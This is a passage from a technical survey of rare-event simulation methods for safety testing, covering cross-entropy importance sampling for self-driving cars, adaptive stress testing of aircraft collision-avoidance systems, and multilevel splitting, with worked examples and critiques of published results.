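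The other cars had to drive like people, so O'Kelly and colleagues trained a driving model on the US Department of Transportation's video recordings of traffic on that road. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. A generator drives in the simulator, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a given action in a given situation came from the recordings. The generator's reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher the more human its driving looks. Because the generator's mistakes affect the situations it faces next during training, it also learns to recover from them. A network trained only to predict what each filmed driver did next drives badly once a small error takes it into a situation that the recordings don't contain.

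Each trained generator represents one style of driving. A multivariate normal fitted to the 404 weights in each one's last layer, across several generators, gives a distribution of styles, and each draw from it produces a slightly different driver. But networks trained on the same recordings also differ because training is random, so the tail of this distribution does not measure how often people drive recklessly.

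The rest of the disturbance consisted of each car's starting position, heading and speed, all drawn from humped distributions with fixed limits. Speeds, for example, lay between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a stationary car in the lane had zero probability and importance sampling could not have produced one.

Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision, which is the distance to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second, for example, gives two seconds. A run counted as dangerous if its score fell below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. The simulator measured distance from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other car and stopped at first contact, so even a crash scored above zero. Sideswipes could score lower than front or rear collisions because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its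 bumpers are. The published probabilities are therefore the probabilities of scoring below the threshold, not of crashing. The videos released with the paper include a crash that scored 0.56 seconds and a run with no crash that scored 0.23 seconds.

### How much faster it was

The proposals kept the general form of the generative model, but their distributions over starting conditions could skew to either side and become narrower. The mean of each driver weight could move by at most 0.01, and the covariance stayed fixed. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the worst 1 percent of runs in each round. The learned proposals boxed the tested car in, sped up the cars behind it by 20 percent and made the other drivers change lanes and brake hard more often.

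They report that the cross-entropy method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as Monte Carlo sampling for the lidar network, and up to 18 times as many for the camera network. The gain in precision was smaller. The table below gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, based on 100,000 runs per method for the lidar network and 50,000 for the camera network. The last column, calculated from the standard errors, shows how many times as many runs Monte Carlo sampling would need for equal precision.

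| Network | Threshold (seconds) | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 | 2.5 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 | 4.4 |
| Lidar | 0.19 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1.5 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | 0.9 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 | 6.4 |
| Camera | 0.23 | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 | 4.5 |
| Camera | 0.24 | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 | 8.2 |
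| Camera | 0.25 | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 | 0.7 |

For each network, the method helps with the rarer events but loses its advantage for the most common. The comparison in the first row is rough because Monte Carlo sampling found only two dangerous runs there.

These gains don't count the runs used to find the proposal. For the lidar network, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If those 500,000 runs had been added to the 100,000 used for Monte Carlo sampling, it would have been more precise than the cross-entropy method at all four thresholds. However, the lidar network took less compute, and O'Kelly and colleagues used it to tune their settings. For the camera network, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the cross-entropy method is still more precise at the three rarer thresholds when those runs are counted.

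All eight cross-entropy estimates are also lower than the Monte Carlo ones. This is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because the thresholds for each network share the same runs. Still, the gap at 0.24 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors, as is the gap between the lidar estimate at 0.19 seconds and a longer Monte Carlo run of 1.3 million, which gave 1,330 ± 32. A proposal that seldom reaches some of the failures would tend to produce low estimates like these.

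### Weights in 500 dimensions

In the one-dimensional example, the right proposal reduces the number of runs about 7,000-fold. One reason O'Kelly and colleagues gained so much less is that importance weights deteriorate as the number of dimensions grows. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals N when all N weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single weight dwarfs the others.

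Suppose 500 standard normal variables describe a scenario and only the first affects safety. A refit to the worst 1 percent of 5,000 runs uses 50 runs. The average of 50 standard normal values typically differs from zero by about 0.14, so the refit shifts the mean of each of the 499 irrelevant variables by about that much by chance. One such shift has little effect, but the effects multiply across variables. For independent normals, shifts of size δ in d variables divide the effective sample size by exp(dδ²). Here dδ² is about 10, so the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 22,000, and 100,000 runs are about as informative as 5.

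O'Kelly and colleagues did their calculations with logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but not this loss. Their tight limits on the proposal prevent much of the loss and keep the simulated drivers realistic, but they also keep the proposal from moving far toward the failures.

The effective sample size cannot be used to detect mode collapse, because it is calculated only from the weights of the samples drawn. Mode collapse is especially likely with a single-peaked proposal. If the example system again fails at −4 and below as well as at 4 and above, the average failure is zero, so the closest bell curve of width 1 is the original p(x). The weighted search then stays near zero and makes no progress, with its level stuck about 1.65 from the centre. If the second region starts at −4.5 instead, the search usually drifts to the right in the first round and settles at 4.23, missing the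 left region and the tenth of the failure probability it contains.

A more flexible family of distributions helps. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos divided the input space into cells and gave each its own probability. This allows any number of peaks, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also tried graphical models, which store only some of the dependencies between inputs.

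### What the same group did next

O'Kelly and Sinha, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, stopped using cross-entropy within a year. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) point out that in high dimensions failure regions are often discontinuous and the weights numerically unstable. They searched instead with multilevel splitting, which approaches rare failures through a series of easier thresholds and needs neither a proposal family nor weights. They then trained a normalizing flow on the failures from this search. A flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one by reversible steps, so the result can have many peaks and still have a density that can be computed, as importance sampling requires.

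They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other cars and varying weather. With the flow as the proposal, the variance of the estimate was about a hundred times smaller than with Monte Carlo sampling, and this time the comparison included the computation used by the search. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, Monte Carlo sampling was more efficient than splitting.

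The failures fell into four clusters, split by weather (direct sun or rain) and by the cars' relative speed. The median likelihood of rain failures was twice that of sun failures. In one of the sun crashes, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of this information and the car accelerated into the one ahead, a fault that testing either component alone would not have revealed.

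Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot came within 0.1 seconds of a collision about once every 1,250 miles. By then its users had driven more than 10 million miles, which at that rate would have meant some 8,000 such events, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Part of the discrepancy arises because the simulated car had no radar, which most OpenPilot cars have, and because real drivers take over when something looks wrong. In 2018 Comma AI put the rate of these takeovers at about once an hour. But the simulated traffic and weather may also have been harsher than real conditions, and a better search algorithm wouldn't reveal that. Norden and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe building and validating the traffic model as an open problem.

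### Errors in the tail

An error in the generative model does more damage the rarer the failure is. Suppose a tester assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the truth is 1.2:

| Failure threshold | Assumed probability | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 4.8 × 10⁻² | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 54 |
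| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 290 |

A tester can check for this without running the simulator again, by recalculating the weights on the same runs to get the failure probability under a different p(x). In the example, 450 runs drawn from the proposal centred at 4.23 give an estimate within about 8 percent of the true figure of 43 in 100,000.

The most useful alternatives to try are probably those with different tails, because the shape of the tail is much harder to learn from data than the spread. A thousand ordinary observations fix a normal distribution's spread to within about 2 percent, so a 20 percent error should soon be noticed. But suppose 99 percent of disturbances are standard normal and the remaining 1 percent, perhaps from distracted drivers, have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is only 1.04, but values above 4 are 30 times as common as under the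 standard normal.

Real traffic seems to have tails like this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration from its recent movements. They then measured how many predicted standard deviations the real acceleration was from the mean, using recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. Deviations above 5 were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. A power law of the form

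probability of a deviation above s = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), with k negative,

came close to the observed frequency, with an average ratio of 0.88.

The figure of 71,000 overstates how wrong the normal shape is. It corresponds to about 4 percent of all observations, which is the most that any distribution can have beyond five of its own standard deviations, by Chebyshev's inequality. In one set of recordings, the fitted curve puts 21 percent beyond five predicted standard deviations, so the network must have predicted too small a spread, or the wrong mean, in some of the data. But the normal distribution also underestimates extreme values in recordings that have fewer of them. For braking and acceleration at one German motorway site, the fitted curve puts 0.5 percent beyond five standard deviations, about 8,700 times as much as a normal distribution does. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulated drivers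 drew their steering and throttle commands from normal distributions.

The effect of a missing tail depends on how failures arise. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of many independent inputs exceeds a high level, when the tester's model cuts off each input's tail. If the tails are light, as in a normal distribution, a large sum usually comes from many small excesses, so the cut does little harm. With heavy tails, it usually comes from one huge value, and a model that excludes that value misses almost all of the probability. Sampling from recorded data also cuts off the tail, because the data contain nothing beyond the largest value observed. In their experiments with heavy tails, this sampling failed even when the number of records approached one over the probability being estimated, and the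 usual bootstrap error bars were far too narrow.

The tail's shape also affects the ranking of failures. Suppose a crash occurs when the car ahead exceeds its expected braking by a total of 20 standard deviations over 25 time steps. Under a normal model, the most likely failure is an excess of 0.8 standard deviations at every step, which has about 10⁸³ times the density of one hard stop with an excess of 20. Under the curve fitted to the German site, the hard stop has about 8 trillion times the density of the 25 small excesses. The search can still find dangerous scenarios when the generative model is inaccurate, as O'Kelly and colleagues argue, but an engineer who trusts the normal model's ranking would work on gentle slowing before emergency stops.

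Recent work has started to check simulated traffic against real crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that even detailed simulators under-sample the crash tail, partly because they vary physical conditions such as friction and sensor noise independently and so miss dangerous combinations. Chen and colleagues report that a simulator using their power law produces crash rates in line with real statistics without later correction. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that the mix of crash types from its generator, CrashSim, closely matches the mix on real roads. However, some of that agreement is built in because CrashSim takes the real mix as an input. A correct mix of crash types also doesn't show how often crashes happen.

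## Aircraft collision avoidance: adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing builds a scenario one time step at a time, whereas the cross-entropy method treats it as one long list of numbers. Building the scenario in steps lets a search keep a dangerous opening and try many continuations of it. At each step, a learning agent picks the disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the agent receives a reward. Over many runs, the agent learns to pick disturbances that make the system fail without being too improbable.

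Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and gives the pilot an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed one such system, ACAS X, to replace TCAS, and the standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still describes TCAS as the system in use.

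According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), test pilots fly a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. Flight tests therefore can't show much about near-collisions, so the search for failures has to take place in simulation. As in the first section's aircraft example, a failure here is a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

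### The reward

In the fuller account that Lee and colleagues published later, the agent receives:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end, where sₜ is the state of the simulated world at step t;
- a bonus R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to one.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the logarithm of a path's density is such a sum, as the first section noted. The logarithm increases with density, so the failure with the largest sum is also the most likely one. The bonus doesn't change this ranking because it is the same for every failure.

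The bonus R_E does matter when the agent compares a failure with a harmless run. In the earlier example, the system fails when a single standard normal disturbance x is 4 or above, and the miss distance is 4 − x. If we omit a constant that all runs share, the most likely failure, x = 4, scores −8 + R_E. A harmless run scores −x²/2 − (4 − x), which peaks at −3.5 when x = 1. With no bonus, the agent would choose x = 1 and never report a failure. With any bonus above 4.5, it chooses exactly x = 4. A suitable bonus is easier to find than a suitable penalty weight in the first section, where either only one particular weight worked or none did.

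Lee and colleagues say that the gap between the bonus and −d must be large enough, but their derivation obscures the reason. Its last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of likelihoods but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. The two objectives are not equivalent, because in the example the product objective would favour the failure at 4 even with no bonus.

The 2015 paper set the bonus to zero. That was probably enough for aircraft, because a run without a near mid-air collision has a miss distance of at least 100 feet. If the reward measures miss distance in feet, as the published values suggest, such a run can score higher than a failure only if its probability density is more than e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times the failure's.

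The first version of the reward gave minus infinity to every run without a failure. These runs all scored the same, so the search was little better than Monte Carlo sampling until it happened to hit a failure. Lee and colleagues therefore switched to the miss distance, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, although it is an imperfect guide to failure. If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above another, the miss distance is 150 feet and there is no near mid-air collision, while two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically have a near mid-air collision with a miss distance of 459 feet.

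### A search that controls only the random seed

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal variables that persist from one second to the next, so the agent can't see, save or restore the full state. Lee and colleagues instead have the agent choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A seed is a number that starts the generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. At each step, the simulator uses the agent's seed to draw the disturbance from p(x | s). To return to an earlier moment, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

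The agent learns by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer Go. Each node of the tree is a moment in the encounter, identified by the seeds leading to it, and each branch is one more seed. Every iteration is a run from start to finish:

1. **Search.** Begin at the root. At a node with N visits so far, add a new random seed if the node has fewer than kN^α branches. Otherwise, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward from that branch onward and n is the number of times the search has taken it.
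2. **Expansion.** On reaching a moment that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
3. **Rollout.** Finish the run with random seeds, which is the same as drawing the remaining disturbances from the generative model.
4. **Update.** Recalculate Q for each branch that the run passed through. If the run has the highest total reward so far, store its seeds.

The term with c steers the search toward branches it has rarely tried. The limit kN^α, called progressive widening, caps the number of branches at a node so that the search returns to existing ones. There are far too many seeds to try them all, and a search that tried a new one on every visit would never identify the good ones. In the ACAS X study, k was 0.5 and α was 0.85, so a node had about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

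The best run often turns up during a rollout, which the tree doesn't record, so step 4 has to store it separately. An engineer can replay its seeds and watch the failure again. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a promising disturbance slightly milder. It can only draw others and keep the better ones.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

For encounters between two aircraft, the generative model came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which built it from a large body of radar data covering the whole US airspace. It supplies realistic starting positions that are likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and it describes how pilots change their speed, turn rate and vertical rate from moment to moment. The agent controlled these changes, and everything else was deterministic. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed the first advisory after five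 seconds and later ones after three.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions and ran a separate 2,000-iteration search from each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them. The three aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre, so the two rates are not comparable. Neither rate is a failure probability, because the search steered toward failure. A near mid-air collision may still have been possible in the encounters where the search found none.

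In one of the two-aircraft failures that the search found, the aircraft are turning toward each other when the first one receives an advisory to climb. Its pilot takes five seconds to react, and in that time the two aircraft cross in altitude. The first aircraft is now below the other and begins to climb toward it. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot takes three more seconds to respond, and the near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. The original advisory would have been sensible without the pilot's initial delay.

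One of the three-aircraft encounters found by the search exposed a design fault. Collision avoidance systems on different aircraft exchange messages to avoid sending two aircraft in the same vertical direction, but they coordinate only in pairs. If aircraft A is to pass above B, and both are to pass above C, only B has conflicting instructions, and it stays level while A climbs and C descends. But if A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, all three have conflicting instructions. In this encounter, all three received an advisory to follow the same climb rate, gained no vertical separation and had a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it.

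The 2015 paper compares the tree search with plain Monte Carlo sampling on the same 100 two-aircraft starting positions, giving both the same computing time, up to about 2,500 seconds. Monte Carlo sampling found no near mid-air collisions, while the tree search found more as its time increased.

This is good evidence that the search can find a failure in a given encounter, but weaker evidence that it is the most efficient way to collect failures. According to FAA figures that Lee and colleagues quote, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000 over some six million simulated encounters from the same radar-based model. At that rate, 100,000 runs, each with a newly drawn starting position, would produce about 17 near mid-air collisions on average. This estimate is rough because the FAA's simulations may have differed in important details, such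 as sensor noise.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the likelihood reward from that of the miss distance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tree search was better at maximising likelihood too, but the chart in the 2015 paper shows total reward, with averages roughly between −2,200 and −1,400. The likelihood part is small by comparison, about −40 for the failure at 36 seconds. The miss distance must therefore have had the most influence on the search until it found a failure, and the likelihood reward mattered mainly in choosing among failures. Much of the realism came instead from the seeds, because every disturbance was drawn from the model of how pilots fly.

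### Testing one system against another

An agency replacing TCAS with ACAS X particularly wants to know where the new system fails and the old one doesn't. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues extended the method to this case in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). They ran two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with each system, and fed both the same seeds. As long as the two systems behave alike, the pilots in both copies act identically.

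The reward has the same parts as before, with the signs reversed for the baseline:

- R_E if the tested system fails, and −d₁ if it doesn't;
- −R_E if the baseline fails, and +d₂ if it doesn't;
- log p₁ + log p₂ at each step.

The reward is highest when one copy ends in a failure and the aircraft in the other miss each other by a wide margin. The likelihood term no longer describes a single event, because only one of the two flights could take place. While the copies match, the term counts every disturbance twice.

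The earlier search had found several encounters in which pilots accelerated hard against an advisory. The ACAS X team already knew about these and wanted to see others, so Lee and colleagues added a penalty for that behavior. Lee and colleagues then searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. At three hours per search, that comes to about 11 months of processor time.

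When ACAS X was the system under test, 28 of the 27,000 paths contained a near mid-air collision that TCAS avoided. Lee and colleagues then swapped the roles and found 39 paths in which TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't. They describe this as 39.3 percent more and find it reassuring that the result agrees with large Monte Carlo studies. Several paths can come from one starting position and be nearly the same failure, so the number of starting positions is a better measure. It shows a larger difference, with 10 for ACAS X failures and 22 for TCAS failures. If the two systems were equally easy to break in this way, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in 20.

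The individual encounters are more useful than the totals. In one, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, they receive no advisory and pass safely. With ACAS X, both receive advisories to level off, but too late to do so before they cross in altitude. ACAS X then strengthens the same advisories, which bring the aircraft back together. ACAS X is designed to alert later than TCAS, and it roughly halved the number of alerts in FAA simulations, but this encounter shows a drawback of alerting later.

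TCAS has trouble with a different pattern, in which two aircraft approach almost head-on and TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross in altitude, so obeying them reduces the separation. TCAS then reverses the advisories, the pilots respond after a delay, and the aircraft cross three times. ACAS X handles the same encounter by choosing a direction slightly earlier and keeping to it.

### What "most likely" meant

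To decide whether ACAS X should alert earlier, a designer has to weigh how often such encounters occur against the extra alerts. The search attaches a number to each failure, but not one that can settle this question:

| Failure | Seconds to near mid-air collision | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude crossing during the pilot's delay | 36 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One aircraft turning fast, the other descending fast | 48 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
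| Three aircraft with conflicting messages | 38 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't: high vertical speeds | 40 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't: fast turn and climb | 45 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't: three altitude crossings | 40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

These are probability densities, so the 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ in the fifth row doesn't mean that the encounter happens 2.7 times in 10,000. Lee and colleagues call encounters of that kind operationally very rare. They describe the density as an unnormalised measure of how likely a path is, which is reasonable for comparing two paths of equal length from the same starting position, but the table contains no such pair.

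Path length affects density because each second multiplies the density by another factor, whose size depends on the units. The failure at 48 seconds has about 12 times the density of the one at 36. If each second adds one random vertical rate, recording it in feet per minute instead of feet per second makes each factor 60 times smaller. The longer path has 12 more factors, so its density would then be about 10²⁰ times lower than the shorter path's. The same problem can arise within a single search, because a run stops as soon as it fails. The reward favours quick failures if a typical factor is below one and slow failures if it is above one.

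The density also leaves out the starting position, which the search holds fixed. One of the encounters found by the differential search begins with two aircraft heading away from each other while turning toward each other. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how the aircraft could have reached that position. A later paper on driving, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), notes that this approach needs a separate search for each starting condition.

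Even for a single starting position, the search returns only the best path it has seen. Tree search with progressive widening converges on the best path as the number of iterations approaches infinity, but it isn't guaranteed to find that path in 2,000 iterations. When the search uses seeds, the path it returns can be much less likely than the best one. The most likely path to a failure usually has small disturbances at most steps, like the design point with its 99 zeros, and random draws will hardly ever be small at every step.

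Lee and colleagues think some of the encounters the search found are even rarer than their generative model implies. In these encounters, two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates vertically toward the other just before they pass. ACAS X gives pilots a traffic alert well before the first advisory, so a real pilot would usually know about the other aircraft. The model had learned from radar how pilots generally fly, but the simulator left out this alert, which changes how they fly near other traffic.

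An expert can make that correction one encounter at a time. Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand and judged how plausible each group was, and the ACAS X team used the results alongside its other tests. The results were useful as examples of how the system fails, but estimating how often each group occurs would have required a different calculation, such as importance sampling.

### Flight plans and ships

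*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a path for the autopilot. For flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the agent chose up to 12 waypoints and the wind at each. The software failed if the length it reported for a turn disagreed with the turn's radius and angle.

The tested software reads a flight plan as a whole, so the agent received its reward only at the end. The reward was log p − d for a harmless plan and 100 times that for a failure, where d is zero at the edge of failure and becomes negative as the failure gets worse. Multiplying by 100 is a risky way to give a bonus because log p is usually negative. A plan that barely fails, with a log-likelihood of −200, scores −20,000, while a harmless plan with the same likelihood and a miss distance of 400 scores −600.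 The reward therefore discourages mild failures and suits a search for severe ones.

Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 | – |

Most of the 4,394 failures are probably not separate problems. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and the paper notes that some failures differ only slightly. In a less obvious case, two waypoints about 486 feet apart caused a turn that went about 3 nautical miles too far. The cross-entropy method started from a poor proposal, which placed waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart, while under the generative model they are about 50 nautical miles apart.

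The paper gives the failures from adaptive stress testing a relative likelihood of 13.1, compared with 1 for Monte Carlo sampling. It defines relative likelihood as a ratio of log-likelihoods and treats larger values as more likely. But when both log-likelihoods are negative, a larger ratio means a less likely failure, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Choosing disturbances step by step has a drawback when testing ships. In earlier studies, the agent set another ship's accelerations at short, regular intervals, and that ship could end up constantly steering at the one under test. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), the agent chooses waypoints instead. It picks a new waypoint only when the ship reaches the previous one, and each must bring the ship closer to its destination. An earlier version with a single hostile ship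 found near-collisions but no collisions, so the new version uses several.

### Pedestrians and deep reinforcement learning

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the tree search with a neural network. They simulated a car approaching a crosswalk and let the network control the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The network takes the pedestrians' positions relative to the car as input and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. Unlike a search over seeds, the network can make a disturbance slightly smaller.

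The table shows the reward for the best collision in three scenarios. Values closer to zero mean a more likely path.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, sensor errors set to zero | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, farther back | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Much of the tree search's disadvantage came from small sensor errors that played no part in the collision but that it couldn't remove.

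Koren and colleagues also report that the network needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps as the tree search. But in their figures for the second scenario, the network took 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million, so the network needed 43 percent as many. They also multiplied the tree search's average step counts by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence. Without that factor, the tree search found its first collision in the second scenario after an average of about 18,500 steps, long before the network finished training.

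Koren and colleagues also replace log p(x) in the reward, using −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from its average in standard deviations. An average disturbance then has no penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on the units of measurement. But this reward can rank a less probable sequence of disturbances above a more probable one. A single disturbance of 10 standard deviations has a penalty of 2.4, while ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation have a total penalty of 6.9, so the reward is higher for the single large disturbance. Under the normal distribution they assume, the ten small disturbances have about 3 × 10¹⁹ times the density.

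In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Only the second scenario revealed a fault to repair, which was that the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. Weighting by likelihood ranks unavoidable crashes low only if the generative model makes people try to avoid them. It gives a low rank to a crash in which an oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, but not to these pedestrian crashes, because the model assumes that a pedestrian on average keeps walking in the same direction, whether or not a car is in the way.

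Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with two cars and two pedestrians in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In all 25 failures that the standard search returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. One of the two remedies they tried was to count a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the search then found a failure in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping.

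The other remedy was a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. With the same number of iterations as the standard search, the search with the bonus again returned 25 failures. Fifteen still involved pedestrians approaching the car, but in four the car braked too little and in six the second car followed too closely. Because the bonus rewards difference as well as likelihood, the mix of failures doesn't show how common each kind is.

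## Image classifiers and simulated vehicles: reaching very rare failures in steps

Unlike adaptive stress testing, multilevel splitting measures how often failures happen. It needs no importance weights, and Norden and colleagues used it on OpenPilot. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. Structural engineers know a version of it as subset simulation, from a 2001 paper by Au and Beck. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces that version back to multilevel splitting.

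Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the idea with coins. The chance of 30 heads in a row is about one in a billion, far too small to measure by waiting for it to happen. But it is also a product of thirty halves, and each half is easy to measure. For a system under test, the steps are robustness levels ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ > … that end at zero:

P = P(r ≤ ℓ₁) · P(r ≤ ℓ₂ | r ≤ ℓ₁) · … · P(r ≤ 0 | r ≤ ℓ_last)

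The tester doesn't need to know good levels in advance, because the procedure sets them as it goes:

1. Draw N disturbances from p(x) and run the simulator on each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest robustness. The highest robustness among them becomes the level ℓ.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N samples again.
4. Move each copy at random, in a way that keeps the samples distributed as p(x) restricted to r ≤ ℓ.
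5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the samples are failures. The estimate of P is 0.1 for each level passed, times the share of failures in the last batch.

Step 4 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. For each copy at x, the algorithm picks a nearby point x′ at random and runs the simulator there. If r(x′) is above ℓ, the copy stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty if that ratio is above one. This rule preserves the distribution because moves in the two directions balance. For example, if x is three times as probable as x′, there are three times as many samples at x, but only a third of their attempted moves to x′ succeed, while every attempted move back succeeds. The rule also stops the samples from drifting toward extremely improbable disturbances, as they did in the cross-entropy search without its weights.

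With 1,000 normal variables, a move that changes all of them by about one standard deviation would almost never pass the density test, because nearly every such move leads farther from the origin. Au and Beck therefore apply the test to each variable separately. About 70 percent of the variables then change, and the simulator runs once to check whether the new point reaches the current level.

### What the copies cost

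If the samples at each level were independent, the errors of the factors would simply add up. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give the usual approximation, where P_k is the probability of passing level k:

(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − P_k) / (P_k N)

Reaching a failure probability of one in a billion takes nine levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth. With 1,000 samples per level, each level adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.081, so the relative error is about 28 percent. The search needs about 8,200 simulator runs if each copy moves once, while Monte Carlo sampling would need about 12 billion for the same precision. Squaring the probability, to one in 10¹⁸, only doubles the number of levels. Keeping the error at 28 percent takes twice as many samples at each level, so the total number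 of runs is about four times as large.

In practice, the copies are not independent, because they start from the same few survivors and may not move far. Zuev tested this on a system with 1,000 standard normal variables that fails when their sum exceeds 200, which has a probability of 1.27 in 10 billion. Over 100 repetitions with 3,000 samples per level, the estimates averaged 1.18 in 10 billion, but their relative error was 74 percent. Independent samples would have given about 17 percent, so the 3,000 samples were only as informative as about 160 independent ones.

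The same loss in the one-in-a-billion example would raise the error from 28 to over 120 percent. Returning it to 28 percent would take about 19,000 samples per level, or 150,000 runs in total, which is still about 80,000 times fewer than Monte Carlo sampling would need. Making more moves per copy also reduces the correlation, but each move requires a run.

The errors are also lopsided. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* repeated a two-dimensional case 500 times and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed, although their logarithms were roughly normal. If Zuev's estimates behave the same way, an error of 74 percent means about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of two of the typical estimate.

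### How often noise fools an image classifier

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to measure how often random changes to a picture make a neural network mislabel it. Each change adds to every pixel an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Robustness is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label.

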